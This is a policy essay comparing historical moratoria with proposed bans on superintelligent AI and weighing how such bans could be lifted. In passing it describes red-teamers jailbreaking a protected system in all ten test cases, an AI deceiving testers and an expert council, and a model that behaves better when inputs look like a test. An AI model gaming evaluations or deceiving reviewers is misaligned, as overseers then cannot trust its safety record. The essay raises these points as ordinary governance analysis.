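Under Article V of the whaling convention, a government that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the zero catch limits. Norway and Russia have never withdrawn their objections, so the ban does not bind them (International Whaling Commission, *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule*, 2018). Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

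Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling in stages in 1987 and 1988, under pressure from the United States. American law would have cut Japan's fishing allocation in US waters by at least half if the US government certified that Japan was undermining the whaling treaty. Japan then relied on Article VIII of the treaty, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research and set the number of whales itself. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research.

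In December 2018, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Japan says it calculates its catch limits by the Commission's method, which the Commission's members have never allowed themselves to use.

Iceland voted against the ban but did not object in time. It left the treaty in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept paragraph 10(e). It promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, and not to allow it after that while talks on the inspection system were making progress. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

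The ban has still greatly reduced whaling. The commercial limit was about 14,000 whales in 1982. In 2015, countries reported killing 1,713, including those killed for research and by indigenous communities, and Norway and Iceland took 844 of these. Campaigners are still asking Japan, Norway and Iceland to stop (End commercial whaling, 2026).

In 2006, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the ban required three-quarters of the vote. In the latest attempt, at Hobart, Australia, in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda, which had voted for the ban in 1982, proposed a path back to commercial whaling. The proposal's supporters gave up on the last day of the meeting (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial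 whaling*). If all 89 current members voted, a higher catch limit would need 67 votes, so 23 members could block it.

### Mining in Antarctica

The ban on Antarctic mining began in 1977, when the states that govern Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty urged their nationals to hold off from mining while the states negotiated rules for it. In 1988, after six years of talks, they completed a convention that would have allowed mining under controls. It could not take effect unless every state that claims territory in Antarctica joined, and Australia and France refused.

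In 1991, the treaty states instead signed the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* in Madrid. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The states had been waiting for mining rules, but once they had them, enough governments decided against mining.

The Madrid Protocol's ban on Antarctic mining continues indefinitely unless the parties amend it, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. People often say that the ban expires in 2048, but that is when it becomes easier to amend, fifty years after the protocol took effect. Until then, every state with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty must agree to an amendment. After that, any of these states can call a review conference, which can adopt an amendment by majority vote if the majority includes three-quarters of the states that had a vote in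 1991.

The amendment would then need ratification by three-quarters of the voting states, including all of the original group, according to *Introducing the Protocol*, a guide from ASOC, a coalition of conservation groups. Any one of the 26 states in that group could therefore still block the amendment. But if an amendment did not take effect within three years of its adoption, any party could leave after giving two years' notice.

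The parties also cannot remove the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force, as the notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* explain. This prevents a period in which mining is legal but unregulated. An AI treaty could similarly keep its ban until a licensing system for the new models takes effect. Governments that opposed any such models could then prolong the ban by refusing to agree on the licences.

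### Fishing in the central Arctic Ocean

The central Arctic Ocean was under ice all year until recently, so nobody could fish there. As the ice retreated, nine states and the European Union agreed to keep commercial fishing out until they knew whether there were enough fish to catch sustainably. The parties include China, Russia and the United States. They signed the agreement in October 2018, and it took effect in June 2021, after all ten had ratified it.

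The *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, requires the parties to do the research they need to decide whether to allow fishing. They had to set up a joint scientific programme within two years, and they must meet at least every two years to review its results. If the science supports a fishery, they can begin negotiating a permanent body to manage it. They can also allow limited experimental fishing under agreed rules, so that researchers can use actual catches to assess a possible fishery.

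The agreement lasts for 16 years, until June 2037, and then renews every five years unless a party objects. Important decisions need consensus, so before 2037 any party can prevent the others from opening a fishery. From 2037, one party can end the agreement by objecting to its renewal. A party can also withdraw at any time with six months' notice, but the agreement would then continue among the others.

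The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement is probably the best model for a conditional AI ban, because it combines a research duty, regular reviews and a fixed term. But it is also the easiest of these bans to keep. The parties said that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable there in the near future, so they are giving up very little for now. The ban would be harder to keep if scientists found large stocks of valuable fish.

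### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain each announced a halt to their nuclear weapons tests in 1958 and had all stopped testing by late that year, without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union had declared its halt in March, after completing a series of tests, but resumed in the autumn when the other two kept testing. The Americans and British stopped when talks on a permanent test ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped.

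The halt in nuclear testing was meant to give negotiators time to agree on a treaty with inspections. President Eisenhower first offered to stop testing for a year, then extended the offer. At the end of 1959, he announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice before it did. From then on, each side waited to see what the other would do.

The negotiators could not agree on how to detect cheating. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides had designed a worldwide network of control posts. American experts then concluded from new data that small underground explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than they had thought. The United States wanted more inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government regarded as a cover for spying. France, which was not part of the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

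At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the most powerful explosion ever set off. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started while diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks. President Kennedy said in 1962 that his country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

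In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. They could detect most of the forbidden tests from outside the other side's territory, so they no longer had to agree on inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop them from developing new weapons.

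### Duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998, members of the WTO agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films, while they studied digital trade. They kept extending the moratorium, usually for about two years at a time, and each extension needed consensus. Exporters of digital products liked the arrangement, but India and some other developing countries argued that it cost them tax revenue.

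In 2024, trade ministers agreed that the WTO's moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions would end at their next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, closed on 30 March without a further extension, and the moratorium lapsed after nearly 28 years. *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), on the specialist site Trade β Blog, commented that universal pledges of commitment count for nothing if the key players do nothing themselves. The WTO's General Council later met for two days without deciding what to do about the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

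Governments are now free to charge these duties, but 67 WTO members have promised not to charge one another under a separate e-commerce agreement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned the agreement's legal status at the WTO, while China and Singapore have defended the group's interim arrangements. If a worldwide AI ban lapsed, a smaller group of states could similarly try to keep it among themselves, but that would not protect them from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

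### Two pauses in biological research

Supporters of an AI pause often cite the halt to some genetic engineering experiments in 1974. Biologists had just learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. That July, a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria, until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them.

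The pause had no legal force, but scientists seem to have respected it. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that became stricter as the risk increased. For some experiments, researchers would have to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers continued to postpone the most dangerous work. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines based on these rules in 1976, and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

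The second pause began in October 2014, after several laboratory accidents and a long dispute about experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The US government stopped new funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause and replaced it with a special review of each risky project before funding.

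This pause affected only work that the US government funded, so privately funded companies and laboratories in other countries could continue. The dispute continued after the new reviews. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this kind while officials wrote a stricter policy.

### What made a ban last

| Case | Form | What people were waiting for | If they failed to agree | Result |
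|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling, since 1986 | Amendment to a treaty's schedule | Better science, then inspections | The ban continued | Still in force, but three countries hunt |
| Antarctic mining, since 1998 | Protocol to a treaty | Rules for mining, before 1991 | The ban continues | Still in force, with a possible review from 2048 |
| Central Arctic fishing, since 2021 | Treaty | Research on fish stocks | It renews from 2037 unless a party objects | Still in force |
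| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Separate announcements | A treaty with inspections | Each government could resume | Collapsed, with a partial treaty in 1963 |
| E-commerce duties, 1998–2026 | Decisions of WTO members | Work on digital trade | The moratorium lapsed | Lapsed in March 2026 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Open letter from scientists | Knowledge of hazards and ways to contain them | Each scientist could resume | Graded safety rules |
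| US virus research funding, 2014–17 | Government funding policy | A risk study and new policy | The pause continued | Review of each project |

Whether a ban continued or expired by default seems to have mattered a great deal. The whaling ban survived even when a majority of members thought it unnecessary, because a minority could block its repeal by voting no. The e-commerce moratorium ended although many members wanted to keep it, because renewing it required every member's consent. If the defaults had been reversed, whalers might well have been hunting legally since the 1990s, and the ban on digital duties might still be in force.

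Seven cases are too few to prove this, however. Also, states determined to end an activity insist on a ban that continues automatically, so that default may sometimes only reflect strong support for the ban.

A high voting threshold also has a drawback when governments can easily leave. The whaling countries could not get enough votes to change the whaling ban, so Norway used its objection, Iceland returned with a reservation, and Japan left. Negotiators could make leaving harder, but some of the most important countries might then refuse to join. In 1982, several governments hesitated to vote for the ban because they feared that the whaling countries would leave together.

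Most of the bans that survived had low commercial stakes. Nobody was mining in Antarctica or fishing in the central Arctic, so no company had to close. Congressional staff already described whaling as a dying industry in 1982, and Spain and Chile were planning to give it up. The biologists at Asilomar had no large genetic engineering industry pressing them to hurry. The e-commerce moratorium also had low stakes, but it ended because any member could refuse to renew it.

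The pauses that ended well had something specific to replace them. At Asilomar, the scientists could match each type of experiment with a level of containment. A review process replaced the pause on virus research. Nuclear negotiators had not agreed on a treaty when the Soviet Union resumed testing, so nothing replaced the moratorium for almost two years.

### Where AI is different

The whaling ban can still protect most whales if three countries kill several hundred each, but a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one developer broke it. Norway's objection did limited damage to the whaling ban. A similar objection to an AI ban would make it close to worthless if the objecting state had a leading laboratory and enough chips.

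Whale biology also changed slowly enough for scientists to spend eight years on a procedure for setting catch limits. AI is changing much faster, so a safety test that took eight years to write would apply to systems that developers had long since stopped using. Better algorithms would also make an AI ban harder to keep over time, much as melting ice makes the central Arctic easier to fish, but a fishing fleet is much easier to see than a computer program.

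Soviet whaling crews hid large catches even though they worked from big ships at sea. Inspectors can likewise find a large data centre, but they cannot easily tell from outside whether it is running a permitted weather model or training a forbidden AI. The Soviet preparations to resume nuclear testing in 1961 also suggest that a government could comply with every term of an AI ban and still be ready to start a forbidden training run within days of leaving it.

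The economic stakes of an AI ban would be far higher than in any of these cases except perhaps nuclear weapons, whose value was military. AI companies already have customers, investors and expensive data centres, and a powerful system could be useful in nearly every industry. A three-year delay before the ban took effect helped persuade governments to end whaling, but AI developers could use such a delay to build the systems that a treaty was meant to prevent.

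AI also has military uses, so the nuclear testing moratorium is the most relevant failure. It had no inspections, each rival feared that the other would gain an advantage, and it lasted less than three years. The 1963 treaty lasted because its parties could check compliance from a distance and could keep developing weapons by testing underground. An AI treaty that banned only what inspectors could reliably detect, such as very large training runs, might last for the same reason. But it would leave the most dangerous work legal if smaller runs became enough to build a superintelligence.

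## Permanent or conditional, and what would lift the prohibition

Legislators in Washington and London have proposed bans on superintelligence that would never expire. Other proposed bans would end after a set number of years, or once researchers and governments had met certain conditions. One plan would let development continue until inspectors found it too dangerous. The choice affects which governments would join a treaty and how hard companies would work to end it, and it determines what happens if experts still can't agree after years of research.

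### Bans with no end date

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar would prohibit superintelligence permanently. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would pause the development of other advanced AI only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to give the department their plans before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call.

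The bill could keep some AI systems banned after the pause ends. Reason points out that it separately forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six precursor characteristics. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The department's new rules would apparently not end that prohibition. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that current models could already automate research. If they are right, many leading models would remain illegal after the pause.

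A "permanent" ban in an American statute has no end date, but a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law. Ending a treaty may take the consent of every party, so a treaty that lasts "until scientists agree" could stay in force longer than a permanent statute.

Sanders's main argument would also support a conditional ban. In a statement from his Senate office, he called for a ban on "systems that humanity cannot fully control". That reason would disappear if researchers learned to control them, but the bill's definition covers systems that exceed human ability whether or not people can control them. Some of the bill's supporters seem to have a temporary ban in mind. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was not speaking for his employer, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill, against self-improving AI, that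 would apply "until we have better control on the situation".

ControlAI's draft of the British bill has no expiry clause and no condition for lifting the ban. It would take effect three months after royal assent and last until Parliament repealed it. Better safety methods would not help a developer who intentionally built a superintelligence, because following a code of practice designed to reduce the risk is no defence. In judging whether a developer was reckless, a court could give credit only for extra precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence's development, not for those meant to manage its risks.

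The draft limits the Home Secretary's emergency orders to stop development, called emergency directions, to six months each. The minister could renew a direction any number of times after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons, but Parliament would not have to vote. The minister could also issue a suspension notice, with no maximum length, to a developer who seemed likely to break the law.

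Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti reports that the American one has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government will not back Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, according to Out-Law.

### A term of years or a list of conditions

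ControlAI has also supported a fixed period. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and three colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years while governments build the institutions to manage it. The 20 years are more a planning target than a date on which a treaty would lapse.

MIRI's researchers would set conditions instead. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but they suggest that states might require:

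- a strong field of alignment research that has solved alignment problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution

They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they prefer an agreement that could last for decades and that leaders could end sooner if the work went well.

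Scher and colleagues say world leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and other problems before lifting the ban. Each added condition would give opponents of AI another reason to keep it in place. Sanders's earlier bill to halt construction of AI data centres sets many conditions. Under the U.S. Senate text, building could not resume until new laws required federal approval of AI products before release. Those laws would also have to ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, and that new data centres create union jobs and do not raise anyone's electricity bill. Even then, the moratorium would continue until one of those laws expressly ended it.

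That last requirement is worth copying in a treaty, so that no party can declare the ban over by itself. The long list is a poorer model because it could keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a dispute over union contracts at a data centre.

### Permission until an institute finds a danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would choose a compute threshold. Developers could train models above it, but would have to let the institutes test them at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developers' security and risk management. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments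 would have to make sure its development paused.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty reverses the burden of proof in MIRI's draft. MIRI's draft makes a developer wait until others are persuaded that larger training runs are safe, while the Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets a developer continue until an institute is persuaded that its model is too dangerous. If nobody can tell, only MIRI's draft requires the developer to wait.

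Scholefield and colleagues are not entirely consistent about who bears the burden of proof. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would put the burden on the developer. But the duty to pause applies only when the institutes find that the risk is unacceptable. The proposal has no rule for cases where an institute is neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous. The institutes may ask the developer for a written argument that the model is safe, but they do not have to.

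The gap matters because unclear results are common. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A chatbot may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would settle the question, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a weapon with the model's help. Such trials are slow, as Anthropic found, so if inspectors have to prove danger, developers will often move ahead before the proof is complete.

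The table shows what each plan would mean while the evidence remained unclear.

| Plan | While nobody can tell whether the systems are safe |
|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill, superintelligence | The ban stays unless Congress repeals it |
| Sanders–Casar bill, other advanced AI | The pause ends once rules exist, and the department then decides on each release |
| British bill | The ban stays unless Parliament repeals it |
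| *A Narrow Path* | Nobody builds superintelligence for 20 years |
| 2025 statement and MIRI's draft | The ban stays |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development continues under inspection |

Permission by default has advantages. Most models above a compute threshold are probably harmless, and the treaty would let people build them. Governments that would never sign a halt might accept inspections, and the institutes would learn much from seeing models early. This approach may be reasonable for ordinary frontier models, but it is much harder to defend for a system that could cause irreversible harm if the tests were wrong. The treaty would no longer permit development by default if one added sentence required the institutes' approval before each new stage.

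### Arguments over permanence

Some people think nobody should ever build the most capable systems. Finke attributes this view to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, citing a paper first published in 2023. Aguirre's current position may be less absolute. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose 2025 statement would let a ban end once there was scientific consensus and public support.

Evidence of safety would not answer the objection of someone who holds the absolute view. A superintelligence that reliably did what its owners wanted could still leave other people with little say over their lives, just as an accurate social-scoring program would still be objectionable in Europe. A permanent ban suits that view, and both bills apply it fairly literally by providing for destruction. A British court would ordinarily have to order an illegal superintelligence destroyed. Sanders and Casar say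 the new American agency would supervise the destruction of any built in the United States.

A permanent ban also resists pressure because it gives lobbyists no deadline to work towards and engineers no test to game. If investors expect superintelligence to be worth $1 trillion to the company that builds it, even a 10% chance that officials will lift the ban is worth $100 billion to them, which would pay for a lot of lobbying and for keeping data centres on standby. A permanent ban would reduce that chance, though not to zero, because lawmakers could still repeal it.

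Finke expects both sides to try to manipulate a conditional ban. Companies would try to meet the condition without regard to its purpose, and opponents of the technology might spend money to keep the ban after safe development had become possible. Besides disputing whether somebody had broken the ban, as they could under a permanent one, the parties could dispute whether it should still exist.

The main drawback of a permanent ban is that somebody would have to enforce it forever. If there were a 1% chance each year that the ban collapsed or a secret project succeeded, the chance of failure over 50 years would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the ban failed, the world would need good safety methods, which companies have less reason to develop under a permanent ban. ControlAI's draft has no programme of safety research. Under a conditional ban, a company that wanted to build superintelligence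 could do so only by helping to make it safe.

A permanent ban would probably attract fewer governments too. Roll Call quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes this is unlikely to give up superintelligence forever, though he might agree to wait if China did. Finke also thinks that a government with no legitimate way out is more likely to cheat. It would be giving up the medicines and wealth that a safe system might eventually provide, including those its own engineers thought were within reach.

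Drafters could try to avoid choosing between a permanent and a conditional ban by defining the banned systems more precisely. Finke suggests that a restriction might not need a lifting condition if it captured the danger accurately, for example by covering AI that can copy itself without human help. States could likewise ban *uncontrollable* superintelligence forever, while a controllable one would be legal as soon as somebody could build it. But the parties would still have to decide whether a given system was controllable, using the same disputed evidence, before anyone finished training it.

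For a treaty, a conditional ban is probably better than a permanent one, because a permanent treaty that the United States and China refused to join would stop very little. But this is true only if meeting the conditions is hard to fake, and the existing proposals contain little detail on how to write them.

### Finke's study of how a ban might end

Finke's paper, which he presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, is a rare attempt to work out the end of an AI agreement before anyone has signed one. He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to limit the compute used in training, while some weaker states stay outside. A violator would mostly suffer damage to its reputation, because the parties would have no technical way to stop one another's computers.

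He first looked for models in agreements on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them includes criteria for deciding that the agreement has succeeded and can end. Their provisions for ending mainly cover a state that wants to leave before then.

Finke judges each way of relaxing a limit by four criteria, listed here in his order of importance:

- *Accuracy.* The condition should track the real risk, even when companies and governments try to manipulate it.
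- *Preservation of sovereignty.* A state should be able to see a way out if its own view of the risks and benefits changes.
- *Verifiability.* Everyone should be able to tell when the condition has come true.
- *Precedent.* Governments are more likely to trust a method that has worked in earlier agreements.

His grades are as follows.

| Way of relaxing or ending the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
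|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifting condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions left for later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

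"Preparedness" includes safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. It is the only row with a high grade for accuracy, but it has no other high grades. By contrast, anyone can check a calendar date, but it has nothing to do with risk.

Finke recommends setting the conditions later. His proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties could then adopt them, extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A party could withdraw with four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites.

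Finke takes the idea from the ozone treaties. In 1985, governments agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI advances much faster than ozone loss, Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the lifting conditions for later. Governments could then sign before scientists had agreed on what "safe" means, and the organisation could see how safety research went under the limits before writing the conditions.

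The plan's greatest weakness is its default rule, under which the limits end unless they are extended. If an extension needs the consent of a powerful state that wants to resume large training runs, that state could reject every proposed condition as too strict and then refuse an extension in the fifth year. The limits would then end even though nobody had shown that anything was safe. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen subset of parties might be enough, but the subset would almost certainly include the United States and China, the two states most able to race to build advanced AI.

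It would be safer to keep the limits in place until the parties adopt conditions for relaxing them than to let the limits lapse. The drawback is that a state that wanted a permanent ban could stall agreement on those conditions. But the parties could still lift the limits a year later, whereas lapsed limits may be impossible to restore once developers have trained the next generation of models.

The grades also support the plan less than they seem to. Finke ranks accuracy first, but he does not grade his recommended option on accuracy, because its accuracy would depend on conditions that nobody has written. He discusses several possible technical conditions and endorses none. His plan would leave the hardest part of the problem to an organisation that does not exist yet, with a five-year deadline.

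His use of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is also doubtful. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI, partly because of that treaty's "relative success". But the naval treaty had a stronger exit than an ordinary withdrawal clause, because any one party could end it for everybody after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, as Japan did. Finke also reports that several parties had already violated the treaty in spirit or outright.

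### Expert consensus and public consent

Both the 2025 statement and MIRI's draft rely on scientific consensus. The parties could appoint a council of experts to judge whether there is a consensus, but they would have to decide what to ask the council. Finke considers having it estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years, with the agreement and without it. As printed, his rule would end the agreement if it substantially lowered the risk, but he must have meant the reverse. The sensible version would lift the limits only when they no longer made much difference to the risk.

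The treaty would also have to define "consensus" with a number. It could, for example, lift the ban only if 18 of the council's 20 members thought the chance of catastrophe was below 10%. That would still be an extremely weak standard of safety. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. A council drawn at random from those researchers would have had seven or eight such members, far more than the two allowed, so the ban would have continued.

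Real councils are not chosen at random. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, while many safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried, so a government could get the result it wanted by choosing its experts carefully. Even an honest majority can mislead, since 18 experts who all rely on one company's test results have only one piece of evidence between them.

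Finke proposes asking narrower questions instead. Governments could list specific technical problems, much as mathematicians did with the Millennium Prize Problems, and the council would judge only whether researchers had solved each one. Members would have less room to bring in their views on unemployment or China. But the list might omit the problem that turned out to matter.

Public consent is a different sort of condition, because agreeing to a danger doesn't reduce it. The "strong public buy-in" in the 2025 statement could mean 60% support in one opinion poll or a vote in each of a hundred parliaments. Finke notes that data on public opinion are sparse in most countries, and polls mean little where people are afraid to criticise the government. Companies could win consent for a dangerous system through advertising, and anger about electricity prices could block a safe one. Parliaments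 could reasonably vote on whether to accept a system after the safety findings are public, but their approval should never replace those findings.

### Safety cases and mathematical proof

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set limit. The developer identifies the hazards, works out how each could lead to harm and explains what would prevent it. A regulator then accepts or rejects the argument. High-risk industries already use numerical risk limits. Scholefield and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year.

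The easiest safety case to make is that a model is too weak to do the harm in question. AISI has helped publish a template for making this argument about hacking risks. The argument would not work for a superintelligence, which would be capable of almost anything. Its developer would have to show either that it would not try to cause harm or that it could not get past its safeguards, and researchers have much less experience with such arguments.

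A safety case is also more likely to fail the more claims it depends on. If it depends on ten claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being true, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is false (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Backup safeguards can help. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 times if their failures were unrelated, but a system clever enough to defeat the first might well defeat the second.

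An experiment Finke describes shows how an AI system could pass a safety test it should fail. Testers with good incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system in ten test cases. Many succeeded in some cases, but nobody did in all ten. When the system was opened to the public as a challenge, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that required a system to survive 3,000 hours of testing without a complete failure would have approved this one.

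Reviewers from a rival country could block a good safety case by asking for endless experiments, or for design secrets that the developer would never hand over. The treaty could limit this by fixing the list of required evidence before the developer applies and allowing new demands only when someone identifies a specific new hazard.

Mathematical proof would leave less room for such disputes, because American and Chinese officials could check it by running the same program. Finke's example is a plan by Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Researchers would extract the algorithms that a trained network had learned, write the safety requirements in a formal language, and prove that the algorithms met them. The proof might rule out a harmful output or put an upper limit on its probability.

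A proof that an AI system will never do anything harmful requires a written definition of "harmful". For example, a proof that a system will never give the recipe for any toxin on a list does not cover a toxin that the system invents. Many AI developers think provably safe AI is out of reach, according to Finke. If they are right, a treaty that required such a proof would in effect be a permanent ban. A government that wanted a permanent ban but could not get others to agree to one might propose the requirement for that reason.

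### A clean record and a joint project

People might feel safer about lifting a ban after several years without a serious AI accident. Courts and insurers already know how to measure damage, although they may struggle to decide whether to blame the system, its user or its owner. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. He warns that someone who wanted to keep a ban could deliberately cause incidents. The count could also rise because more people were using the same models, or fall because companies had stopped reporting.

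Even an honest clean record would be very weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, so it would be a poor reason to lift a limit, though a serious incident can be a good reason to keep one. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 45%, there would still be about a 5% chance of five quiet years in a row (0.55⁵). Showing with 95% confidence, from the record alone, that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The record would also cover only the weaker systems that the ban allowed.

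The joint international project on MIRI's list has a different purpose, which is to let the leading countries build AI together so that none has to cut corners to stay ahead of the others. Inspectors could easily confirm that the project existed, but its existence would not make its models safe, because an international team can train a misaligned system as easily as a national one. Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemptions that several other proposals would give to an international laboratory.

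Making a joint project a condition for lifting the ban would also let any state that had to take part block the lifting by staying out. Finke adds that the project could become powerful relative to the governments that created it, which might make them reluctant to start it. It would be better to treat a joint project as a way to develop AI after the safety conditions are met than as one of those conditions.

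### Requiring one condition or all of them

States could combine several conditions, and how they combined them would matter a great deal. Suppose a treaty has four conditions. A dangerous system has a 20% chance of meeting each one, a safe system has a 20% chance of failing each one, and the errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of approving a dangerous system | Chance of rejecting a safe system |
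|---|---|---|
| Any one condition is enough | 59% | 0.16% |
| All four are necessary | 0.16% | 59% |

Requiring all four conditions looks right for superintelligence because the first error would be so much worse. But governments would probably wait a long time for the benefits of a system that was already safe. The four conditions would also protect people less than the table suggests, because their errors would be related. A system that deceived the testers could also mislead the expert council.

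### A limit that rises in steps

Finke imagines raising the compute limit in steps, each with its own condition. If a ban were lifted all at once, the first mistake would be the largest possible one.

Suppose a treaty begins with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and allows the limit to triple at most once every 18 months. Before each increase, developers must have trained at least two models near the current limit. Reviewers must have accepted a safety case for each, and people must have used both for a year under monitoring without a serious incident. If any of these conditions is not met, the limit stays the same.

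Better algorithms would make each step larger. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, as they might under restrictions on research, they would contribute a 1.8-fold gain over 18 months, and tripling the FLOP limit as well would produce a 5.5-fold step. If they improved threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues report from past trends, the step would be almost 16-fold. To keep each step to a factor of three, the parties could raise the limit only about 1.6-fold in the first case and would have to cut it by about 42% in the second.

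| Years from the start | Permitted capability, in today's FLOP | FLOP limit if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | FLOP limit if they improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1.5 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 4.5 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The FLOP limit in the last column falls at every step, even though developers are allowed to build more capable models each time. Politicians would have trouble explaining that a lower limit was a relaxation.

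Suppose the first increase goes well, but in the third year reviewers find that one of the two new models behaves better when its inputs look like a test. They reject its safety case. To hold the permitted capability at 3 × 10²⁴ while algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, the parties have to cut the limit from 1.6 × 10²⁴ to about 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer can fix the problem and apply again. Meanwhile, the most capable model trained under the treaty is only about three times beyond the starting point.

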